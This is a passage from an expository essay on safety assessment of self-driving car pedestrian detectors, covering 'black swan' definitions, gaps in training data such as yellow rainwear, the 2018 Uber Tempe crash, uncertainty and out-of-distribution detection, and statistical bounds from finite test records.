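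Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object that Aven's definition is too broad. They would reserve "black swan" for events unknown to everyone, because they think the wider use can mislead people and lead to poor risk management. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, also use the black swan to illustrate only this kind of event. The advantage of the narrower usage is that it stops a developer from giving the same name to a failure that no one could have known about and one that the developer could have discovered by asking someone who knew. Aven's three kinds are still useful for deciding what to do next, provided that the safety case specifies which kind the feared failure is.

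### Fault tolerance where testing falls short

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), writing about advanced AI systems in *Safety Cases*, define a black swan as a rare but catastrophic failure, whether or not it surprises anyone. A system usually receives far more inputs in use than during evaluation, so an input that triggers the failure may never come up in testing but still occur after release. They regard this as a fundamental barrier to showing that every system in a large population will always behave safely.

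They therefore argue from fault tolerance, the ability of a system to stay safe when a part fails. Their example is a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing, although some cable will snap once the manufacturer has sold enough cars. Designers can give each wheel its own brake system so that the driver can still stop. The AI counterpart is a group of models that check each other, arranged so that several would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe.

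The argument has two steps. Developers first monitor how often individual models fail independently and show that these failures are unlikely to coincide. They then list the causes that could make several models fail together and argue that each is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the list is complete.

The same reasoning could apply to the invented car if it had a radar that could trigger braking without the camera. Suppose each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person about once in a million encounters. But if a shared cause makes both miss once in 10,000 encounters, the combined failure rate is about 100 times as high.

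A yellow coat that confuses the camera should make little difference to the radar, which does not register colour. A second camera running the same network would probably make the same mistake, and so would every other car of the same model. Combining different types of sensor can work even if nobody has thought of yellow coats, which makes it more useful against surprises than Gansch and Adee's doubts about redundant sensors might suggest. However, it still depends on somebody having thought of the causes of failure that the sensors share.

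### Surprises in an unchanging world

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can occur in an unchanging environment because people misjudge it. They call these "S-black swans", where the S stands for "stationary". Many accounts attribute black swans to a changing environment, such as the arrival of e-scooters on the road, but Lee, Park and colleagues consider that explanation incomplete.

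They work with a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and receives a reward, positive or negative, for each choice. Let *P(s, a)* be the real probability of action *a* occurring in situation *s*, and *R(s, a)* its real reward. Daggers mark what people believe. Their informal definition of an S-black swan then comes to

$$P^{\dagger}(s,a) = 0 < P(s,a) \quad \text{and} \quad R^{\dagger}(s,a) > R(s,a)$$

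People believe the event is impossible when it has a small probability, and they expect a better outcome than they would get. In the invented case, *s* could be a person in yellow rainwear on the road and *a* the decision to rely on the camera. A developer might believe that this never happens and that the car would stop in time if it did. If the detector misses such people, both beliefs are wrong, even though nothing about the road has changed.

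Lee and colleagues prove that distorted beliefs don't change the best choice in their simplest models, but can change it with as few as three situations and two steps, even when people judge the rewards correctly. They also find that over longer periods the value people estimate approaches the value implied by their distorted picture of the world, but a gap between that picture and reality can remain. Its size depends on how badly people misjudge the rewards, how many S-black swans there are and how likely they are.

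These results are about idealised models. Lee and colleagues give the collapse of Lehman Brothers as a historical example and attribute it to a sudden correction of investors' false perceptions, but a bank failure has many possible explanations. Their point about estimates still applies to a developer who keeps analysing recordings whose labels omit clothing. Street footage that shows what people wear in the rain could correct the developer's view, but watching for new kinds of vehicle would not.

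### The dispute over excuses

Paté-Cornell objects that people in industry and government have used "black swan" and "perfect storm" as excuses to wait for an accident before acting on a risk. *Thinking the unthinkable*, a paper on industrial accidents, cites the 1984 Bhopal accident and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as disasters that people have called black swans to argue that nobody could have prevented them.

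The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association also uses Deepwater Horizon as an example of a black swan, on the grounds that the combination of events was unforeseen. That combination included a misread pressure test and a failure to notice fluid entering the well, although the inflow was visible in the log data. The crew therefore had evidence they could have used to stop the accident, even if the complete sequence surprised everyone. An event can be a black swan in Aven's sense and still be preventable.

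Koopman makes the same complaint about "edge case", which people in the self-driving industry use for a rare or unusual situation. He says companies too often use the term to deflect attention from an embarrassing incident. He proposes to define an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the road. Heavy parkas in summer can be edge cases, and so can high-visibility vests if the developer collected its data away from construction zones.

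By this definition, yellow rainwear could be an edge case even in a city where it rains every other day. The assessor would have to examine the training data to find out, because the 10,000 test encounters do not show what the network was trained on. The assessor would also have to do more than count examples of yellow rainwear, since an edge case can be an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. Koopman contrasts a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. A car should treat the two differently, although both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign.

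Koopman's definition lets a developer check for an edge case before anything goes wrong, although he doesn't specify how few examples count as too few. He also says that any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. Because the term then applies to every such mistake, it can't excuse one or help explain a particular collision.

The argument for the black-swan framing is that a safety case needs a way to refer to failures nobody has listed. Koopman himself says that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases and that adding training data does not always fix a known one. Delseny and colleagues say that conventional safety assessments often cover only "foreseeable conditions", with the results revised after accidents. An entry for unlisted failures makes this limit clear to readers, who might otherwise think the list of known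 hazards is complete.

That entry needs practical measures, or it becomes another excuse. Taleb recommends making systems robust to errors rather than trying to improve predictions, and Paté-Cornell recommends monitoring warning signs and near misses. For the invented car, the measures could include the independent radar, a lower speed limit in rain and a record of every late detection.

### When the label is informative

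The association advises analysts to state for whom and when something is unknown. This suggests that the label "black swan" is informative if the developer applies it before a failure, states whose knowledge it refers to and what those people did to look for the problem, and names a measure that would protect people if the failure occurred. It must also be possible for evidence, such as an earlier report of the same failure, to show that the label is wrong.

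"A missed pedestrian in yellow rainwear would be a black swan" fails this test because it omits whose knowledge it refers to and what they did to find out. A more informative entry would record that, by a given date, the developer and two outside laboratories had searched published failures and varied clothing, weather and lighting in tests without finding any further cause of dangerous misses. It would also record that, in case they overlooked one, the radar can brake without the camera. If somebody later finds a report of such a cause that predates the entry, the developer has to correct the entry and test the detector for that cause.

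## Tracing a missing training scenario to an unpredictable failure

If no training image shows a person in yellow rainwear, the detector may do as well on such people as on others, or it may miss every one of them. Nothing in the training results shows which. An assessor could ask for a wider safety margin to allow for somewhat worse performance, but these results give no reason to expect that any drop would be that small.

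### What training settles and what it leaves open

Training sets a network's internal numbers, called weights. A toy detector with only two weights shows what happens where there are no training images. It receives two measurements of a patch of the picture. One is *h*, which is 1 if the patch contains a human outline and 0 if not. The other is *y*, the amount of yellow, which is 1 for a typical warning sign. Its score for "pedestrian" is

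$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ah + by)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the weights. Suppose the training set has *p* images of pedestrians wearing no yellow and *s* images of yellow signs. Training raises *a* until the pedestrians score close to 1 and lowers *b* until the signs score close to 0. The score for a person in a yellow coat depends on the sum of *a* and *b*, which no training image tests.

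Training still gives the sum a value. Under the standard method (gradient descent on the logistic loss), the score for the coat approaches *p*/(*p* + *s*) as training continues. If the developer happened to collect 20 signs for every pedestrian, the person in the coat scores about 0.05. With the proportions reversed, the score is about 0.95. Both versions classify every training image correctly. The score also depends on design choices. If an engineer feeds in the yellow measurement at twice the scale, the score approaches *p*/(*p* + 4*s*) instead, so with equal numbers of images it drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

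Real detectors have millions of weights, and many more settings of those weights fit the same images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that the training objective does not constrain a model's behaviour outside the training distribution, so several hypotheses remain plausible, and choosing between them requires added assumptions or expertise.

The random starting weights can then make a difference. In the toy detector their influence fades with long training, but in large image classifiers it can persist. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, could produce models that scored almost the same on the ordinary test but substantially differently on corrupted images. The problem remained in larger models trained on more data.

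Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, add that a network may learn incidental details of the training set, such as the proportion of signs in the toy example. They also warn against treating successful training as verification, because training consists of fitting the model to that set.

Object detectors also usually treat anything without a label as background, so they learn not to report it (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*). If the invented developer's images contain many unlabelled yellow barriers, the detector may have learned not to report large yellow shapes.

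A developer with recordings in light and moderate fog can measure how detection distance shrinks as the fog thickens and make a cautious guess about slightly denser fog. If a kind of clothing never appears in the recordings, the developer has no such trend to extrapolate from.

### Four kinds of gap in the data

Koopman pictures training data as dots on a plane, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A new situation can lie between the clusters or far from both. It can also be a part of normal driving too rare to have appeared in the data, or a new combination of familiar things.

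| Gap | Koopman's example | What can go wrong | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between clusters | A damp road after the rain has stopped | The system treats it as fully dry or fully wet | Recordings of the conditions in between |
| Far outlier | A frozen or flooded road | The system has no basis for a response | Recordings from another season or place |
| Rare but legitimate case | A dry road made slippery by oil or sand | The system responds as if the road had normal grip | Far more driving, or staged examples |
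| New combination | A construction worker holding a stop sign | The system recognises each part but misjudges the scene | Examples of the combination itself |

Koopman illustrates the rare case with lottery tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a winner. A model trained on a sample without a winner would learn nothing about the prize that matters most. Severe crashes are also rare per mile but account for much of the risk.

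Missing combinations of objects are hard to find by counting examples of each object. A training set may contain thousands of pedestrians and thousands of stop signs but no student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Koopman asks whether a car would recognise the student as a pedestrian or whether the sign would override that classification.

Yellow rainwear could belong in any of the last three rows. If the developer drove only in dry weather, a wet street full of raincoats is far from anything in the data. If the developer drove in all weathers but met nobody in yellow, it is a rare case, and more driving would eventually supply examples. If the data include yellow safety vests by day and dark coats in the rain, the gap is the combination of yellow clothing and rain. The assessor needs to know how the developer collected the data before recommending a remedy.

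### People in bright yellow clothing

Koopman reports that an early perception system struggled with bright yellow clothing, which closely matches the toy example. Its training data apparently lacked rain and construction zones, where such clothing is most common. The data still included yellow road signs. Koopman attributes this type of failure to the system treating anything yellow as a road sign.

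He does not name the system or say how many people it missed, and his "apparently" indicates that he inferred the gap in the training data. His account is therefore a plausible diagnosis, which a developer could test by taking images in which the detector finds a pedestrian, changing only the colour of the clothes, and checking whether the detection disappears. The developer could also add yellow clothing to the training set and retrain, but the result would be inconclusive if the failure persisted, because retraining does not always fix a failure even when the diagnosis is right.

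Production cars have shown related problems in controlled tests. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing in the dark, varying the dummy's clothes and the lighting at the crosswalk. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. The table gives the average reduction in speed for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams.

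| Car and added lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on black | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips, which follow the pattern on road workers' outfits and help human drivers recognise a moving person. Doubling the light made the Honda worse at stopping for white clothes. Nobody could have predicted either result from tests with black clothes alone. IIHS does not know why the two systems performed poorly with the strips. The training data may have had gaps, or bright reflections may have disturbed the sensors, so the study is evidence of unpredictable behaviour but not of its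 cause. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item on tests by the American Automobile Association, similarly reports that the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### The Tempe crash and a missing assumption

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, while a human operator sat behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but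 never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
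| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's past positions, so it could not detect that the woman was steadily crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It might have predicted her crossing from her speed, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

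The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers were worried about false alarms, so they had made it wait one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. When that second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and in such cases the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking down, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

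The NTSB report does not establish what the training images contained. A shortage of images showing a person pushing a bicycle, a combination of familiar things, could explain why the classification kept changing. But a lack of experience with people crossing mid-block cannot explain why the system was not designed to account for them. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber had trained them for such encounters.

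The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Its software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation, a full stop under these limits takes about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at its initial speed. If the system had kept the woman's earlier positions and used them to predict her path at least 2.6 seconds before impact, it could have stopped in time even while classifying her as a bicycle. More training images might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have changed the rule that discarded her earlier positions.

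After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history and to allow for jaywalking. In the company's simulation, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. That version had both better classification and better path prediction, so it is unclear from the simulation which improvement was decisive.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

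### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Missing training data would be less dangerous if the detector flagged unfamiliar inputs, because the car could slow down. The detector's ordinary score does this poorly. Suppose the toy detector trains on equal numbers of pedestrians and signs until it gives pedestrians a score of 0.99 and signs 0.01. A person in a coat with as much yellow as a sign gets 0.5, which reasonably indicates doubt. A person in a large cape with twice as much yellow gets 0.01, the same as a real sign. The person in the cape is less like anything in the training set, yet gets a more extreme score, because the score measures how far an input lies to one side of a boundary, not how many similar examples the detector was trained on.

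Koopman says that machine learning by nature tends to be over-confident on edge cases, and he calls knowing when to ask for help a huge technical challenge. A missed pedestrian may also have no confidence score, because a detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches the score to the box. If it draws no box around the person in the cape, the braking software receives nothing it could treat as doubtful.

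### What disagreement between networks reveals

Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs they compare. The networks should agree where the training images determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. If five networks gave scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 for the same figure at the kerb, their disagreement would be a reason to slow down.

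Agreement between detectors is less informative than disagreement. Five toy detectors trained for long enough with 20 signs per pedestrian would all wrongly score the person in the yellow coat at about 0.05, whatever their starting weights, because they had the same lopsided data and the same design. The ensemble of five detectors in *GroupEnsemble* (2026) also shares a single pretrained encoder, the part that turns an image into features, and only the later parts train separately. If the encoder loses the details that distinguish a coat from a sign, none of the five can recover them.

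Ensembles have had mixed results in experiments on road scenes. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested ensembles of four networks that label every pixel of an image, using a driving dataset with 3,420 training images. A standard ensemble did best on most measures, but its confidence scores matched its accuracy less closely than a single network's did. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared ensembles with a single model that divides its work among specialised parts, using highway and city images corrupted to varying degrees. The ensembles' confidence scores often matched their accuracy more closely than the single model's did.

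Corrupted images are also the wrong test for the raincoat problem. *GroupEnsemble* tests its detectors on city scenes with simulated fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. This shows how they perform when familiar pedestrians are harder to see, but gives little indication of whether they would disagree about a clearly visible pedestrian of an unfamiliar kind.

### How well alarms for unfamiliar inputs work

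An out-of-distribution detector is a separate check that raises an alarm when an input is too unlike the training data. Czarnecki and Salay describe one version, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. Such a detector might miss a single unfamiliar detail, such as a yellow coat, when the rest of the street looks ordinary.

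Ilyas and colleagues measured how many of the unknown objects on a road a detector finds. They used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street photographs and trained a detector to report these as an extra class, "unknown". The training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 inserted objects. They compared this detector with one trained only on ordinary road users and with VOS, an established method that judges whether the boxes a detector has already drawn contain something unfamiliar. They tested all three on real photographs of obstacles that had not been used in training.

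| Test set | Ordinary detector | VOS | Trained with inserted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle (557 objects) | 25.5% found, 144 false alarms | 2.9% found, 17 false alarms | 85.2% found, 471 false alarms |
| RoadAnomaly (731 objects) | 60.9% found, 6,772 false alarms | 39.8% found, 2,359 false alarms | 57.3% found, 1,222 false alarms |
| LostAndFound (1,928 objects) | 28.7% found, 3,932 false alarms | 17.3% found, 921 false alarms | 64.6% found, 2,565 false alarms |

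VOS did badly because it can only score boxes the detector has drawn, and the detector often drew none. Training with inserted objects helped a lot on two of the sets. But about half of the detections from the detector trained this way were false on RoadObstacle, and it missed more than a third of the objects on each of the other two sets. Ilyas and colleagues note that this kind of training works less well when the inserted objects don't resemble the ones the detector later encounters, so someone still has to anticipate roughly what those objects will be like.

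A more direct test for pedestrians is whether an alarm would catch a missed person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested this on everyday photographs, not road recordings. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. The study then added monitors that reject images on which the detector seems unreliable, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. With three standard out-of-distribution methods, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the accepted images, which is hardly an improvement. Most of its misses were in images that did not look unusual.

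Their own monitor learned from examples of the detector's successes and failures. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects images where the two diverge. This raised the figure to 84.5%. The gain was much smaller on kinds of image unlike those it had learned from. The figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, and the average over six unfamiliar categories, mostly drawings and other artwork, rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar images, but its results table contradicts this.

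False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows two earlier methods marking tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. A car that braked for every such alarm would itself be a hazard, so developers would have to make the monitor less sensitive or delay the car's response. Uber used a one-second delay in Tempe for the same reason.

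None of these experiments included people in unusual clothing. *U-SEG* (2026) points out that out-of-distribution tests need suitable images, so a developer who wants to rely on an alarm for yellow rainwear would have to record some. The safety case should treat "the alarm will catch it" as a claim that needs its own evidence.

### From a scenario to a targeted test

The assessor can turn a worry about one missing scenario into a sequence of checks.

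1. Describe the scenario in terms that someone can search for and stage. "Yellow rainwear" should become coats, capes and trousers, with hoods up and down, in daylight and at night, on wet and dry roads, with and without yellow signs nearby. State what the car has to do in each case.
2. Write down the suspected mechanism and what it predicts. If the detector confuses yellow with signs, large capes should cause more misses than narrow yellow stripes.
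3. Search the training data and the test data separately. Czarnecki and Salay recommend extra labels for features such as clothing, which allow the developer to count how often each occurs. Without them, the developer needs a search tool or people to look through the images. The chief executive of Motional, a robotaxi company, said that less than 1% of its fleet's driving data is helpful, according to Tech Brew, and the company built a machine-learning tool to find that part.
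4. Check the search itself. Hide 50 staged pictures of yellow coats among the images. If the tool finds only 40, it misses about a fifth, and an empty result elsewhere does not prove that there are no examples.
5. Count different people, places and days, not frames, because 2,000 frames may show one person on one afternoon. Then count combinations such as yellow coats at night. Look at the labels as well, in case someone marked a person in a cape as an object.
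6. Follow one encounter through the rest of the system. Find out what happens to the tracking history, the predicted path and the brakes if the classification changes every half second. Ask which kinds of behaviour the designers assumed would not occur.
7. Stage matched tests in which the same person walks the same route in the same light and changes only the coat. Record the distance of first detection, the classification, the score and any alarm. Keep these recordings out of the training set.
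8. Repeat the test on several versions of the network trained with different random seeds. If some pass and others fail, the training data do not settle the matter, and the version that passed may owe its success to chance.

After a failure at any point, the developer returns to earlier work. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes developing a dependable person detector under ISO/PAS 8800 as an iterative cycle that runs from safety requirements through data collection and algorithm selection to evaluation. In the raincoat case, the developer might have to rewrite the requirement to mention clothing before collecting new data.

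If the developer stages 300 crossings in yellow rainwear and the detector reports every person in time, that is strong evidence that it doesn't miss everyone dressed this way. It could still miss some of them, and the test provides little evidence about conditions the developer didn't stage. Five garments, four light levels, three backgrounds, three distances and two walking directions already make 360 combinations, more than the number of crossings. Actors who know they are in a test may also walk more predictably than people hurrying out of the rain.

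The result applies to the version of the network that the developer tested. If the data search found hundreds of varied examples of yellow rainwear in the training set, the developer has reason to expect a retrained version to pass too. If it found none, the detector passed for some other reason, and the developer should repeat the crossings after every retraining.

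## Calculating what a finite test set can bound

The detector's 10,000 encounters without a dangerous miss put an upper limit on its miss rate if the encounters are independent and representative. They are independent if, for a given miss rate, the result of one encounter doesn't change the odds for the next. They are representative if each kind of encounter is as common in the test as on the road.

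### The bound from a clean record

Let *p* be the probability that the detector dangerously misses a pedestrian chosen at random from those the car will meet. It then gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 0.1%, the detector would have had about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 10,000 encounters, so the record all but rules that rate out. If *p* were 0.01%, the chance would have been 37%, so the record is compatible with that rate. Assessors usually draw the line at 5%:

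$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 10,000 encounters the bound is 0.03%, or one miss in about 3,300. To support a target of one miss in a million, the developer would need about three million clean encounters. The criterion of 99.99% used earlier allows one miss in 10,000 and needs about 30,000 clean encounters. With only 10,000, the developer can claim to meet that criterion at 63% confidence.

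One miss raises the numerator to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. Two misses in 40,000 encounters, as in the earlier example, give an estimated rate that meets the criterion, but the 95% bound is 6.3 in 40,000, or about 0.016%, which does not.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means a test would show no failures at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean the detector has a 95% probability of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was to meet it before the test.

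### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same formula gives a widely cited figure about self-driving cars. In a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars are as safe as human drivers. Drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a fatality. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports this figure from the study. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that showing a fatality rate 20% lower than the human one would take about five billion miles, using a test that allows for some deaths.

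Researchers had described the problem for other software long before. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite two papers from 1993 on "ultra-high" reliability, meaning failure rates too low for any practicable test to confirm. Butler and Finelli argue, in the words of their title, for the "infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software". Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* for the view that Bayesian inference can ease the difficulty. Testing against a target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the software and 340 years with a thousand copies.

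These limits apply to testing alone. A developer can still make a weaker claim, bring in other kinds of evidence, or break the claim into parts that are easier to test. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examine such options for automatic emergency braking, starting from an example in ISO 21448. The hazard in the example is a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. The developer uses traffic statistics to find an acceptable rate of harm, *A*, and then has to drive a distance of

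$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A}$$

without any unintended braking. Here *α* is the largest acceptable chance that a system worse than the limit passes the test, so *α* = 0.05 gives 3/*A* again.

If the acceptable rate is one rear-end collision in 10 million kilometres, the test distance is 30 million kilometres. This treats every unintended braking as a collision, which is stricter than necessary. ISO lets the developer allow for the probability that another car is close behind, that its driver cannot react in time, and that the impact is severe enough to count. If these three probabilities multiply to one in 20, the car may brake unnecessarily once in 500,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls to 1.5 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the three probabilities.

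They rate ten ways of reducing the test distance on a scale they call subjective, and find that all have gaps or other substantial shortcomings. None can fully replace field tests. The problem gets harder as cars become more automated. They quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggesting that cars which drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as current driver assistance, but the usual derivation would require an infeasible test distance for such cars.

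### A sample that leaves people out

A long test can still give a bound far below the true miss rate. Suppose the car goes on sale in a rainy city where people in yellow rainwear make up 0.5% of encounters, rather than the one in 20,000 assumed earlier, and the detector misses half of them. Its true miss rate is then at least 0.25%, about eight times the bound of 0.03%.

The formula is still correct. A representative sample of 10,000 encounters would have contained about 50 people in yellow rainwear and produced about 25 misses. The chance of such a sample containing nobody in yellow rainwear is less than one in a billion billion, so the recordings cannot be a representative sample of that city's encounters. More recordings from the same routes would make the error worse, because after a million encounters without a miss the bound would be 0.0003%, while the true rate would still be 0.25%.

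An assessor can use this reasoning to check whether a test set was sampled fairly. If a feature occurs in a share *s* of real encounters, a fair sample of *n* lacks it with probability about e^(−*ns*). The assessor can count umbrellas, prams, wheelchairs and bright coats on ordinary streets and compare the counts with those in the recordings. If a fair sample would contain ten examples on average and the test set has none, the sampling was almost certainly biased. The check is weak for very rare features. At the earlier share of one in 20,000, a fair sample would lack yellow rainwear about 61% of the time. The check also covers only features that somebody has thought to count, so the assessor needs another way to estimate the "missing mass", the total probability of all the kinds of encounter not yet seen.

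A biased sample can still be useful if the developer knows how it is biased. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to giving a vision component one failure rate for all conditions, because the component is more likely to fail in heavy rain than on a clear day. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night", collect evidence for each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. They report that in tests of a detector trained on driving images, this exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden.

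The effect on a bound can be large. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 clean encounters were in dry weather and 500 in rain, while on the road 20% are in rain. At 97.5% confidence for each group, the miss rate is at most 0.039% in dry weather and 0.74% in rain. Weighted by the real shares, the combined bound is about 0.18%, six times the pooled bound. Each group's bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound still has at least 95% confidence. Finer divisions leave fewer recordings in each group, and a division by weather and light does not address a problem with clothing.

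Betschinske and colleagues describe another way to split the problem, which suits the raincoat case. The developer separately estimates how often a trigger occurs and how often the system fails when it does. Suppose a street survey of 10,000 pedestrians finds 50 in yellow rainwear, and the detector then detects the person in all 1,000 staged crossings by people dressed this way. Again at 97.5% confidence for each bound, people in yellow rainwear make up at most 0.66% of pedestrians, and the detector misses at most 0.37% of them. Yellow rainwear therefore adds at most 0.0024 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Testing with random encounters would take about 120,000 of them without a miss to give a bound that low.

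The result depends on the staged crossings being a fair sample of real crossings in yellow rainwear, so representativeness is still in question, but for a smaller group. The same question arises in all scenario testing, because engineers choose difficult situations on purpose. Three hundred passed scenarios bound the failure rate at 1% for the process that generated them, and someone still has to relate that process to real driving. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite a 2025 paper by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that calls for a stronger statistical foundation for such tests. That paper identifies gaps in deciding when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk, and what a developer may claim about a simulator's realism. An assessor who only partly trusts a simulator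 can discount its results, but must justify the size of the discount.

### Repeated frames, reused tests and new versions

The bound for a video of 10,000 encounters is 3 divided by 10,000, even if the video contains a million frames, because the requirement concerns whole encounters and frames of the same person are not independent trials. Dividing by the number of frames would make the bound 100 times too small.

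Encounters can cluster as well. Survey statisticians use a rough correction: if the data come in groups of *m* with correlation *ρ* between results in the same group, then *n* results are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 10,000 encounters came from 200 drives with 50 pedestrians each, and the correlation within a drive is 0.1. They are then worth about 1,700 independent encounters, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.18%. A clean record cannot supply the value of *ρ*, because it contains no failures that could cluster. The developer has to estimate it from milder errors, such as late detections, or from earlier versions.

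Reusing a test set also weakens the bound. Suppose a developer tries 40 versions of the network, each with a true miss rate of 0.03% and a 5% chance of passing the test without a miss. If the results are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one version passes. That chance is lower if the versions tend to miss the same people, but the usual 5% error rate is still too optimistic when the developer selects a version because it passed. If the developer also retrains on the encounters that earlier versions missed, a pass partly reflects how well the network has learned the test set.

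Stopping rules matter too. In the test that Betschinske and colleagues describe, the developer fixes the distance in advance and may not extend it after a failure, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. Depending on how serious the failure was, the developer has to modify the system and begin a new test.

Restarting the test count after a failure and repair discards the information that the failure occurred. Littlewood and Wright (1997), cited in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper, show that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their example, software must handle 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failure to pass. After one failure, the cautious rule raises the total to 9,229. If the failure came at the hundredth demand, the software would therefore need more than 9,000 further demands,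 compared with 4,602 if the count restarted.

Updates also reduce the evidence that applies to the current product. If the developer tested ten successive versions on 1,000 encounters each, all without a miss, the last version's own 1,000 encounters bound its miss rate at 0.3%. The other 9,000 count only to the extent that the developer can show the changes did not make misses more likely.

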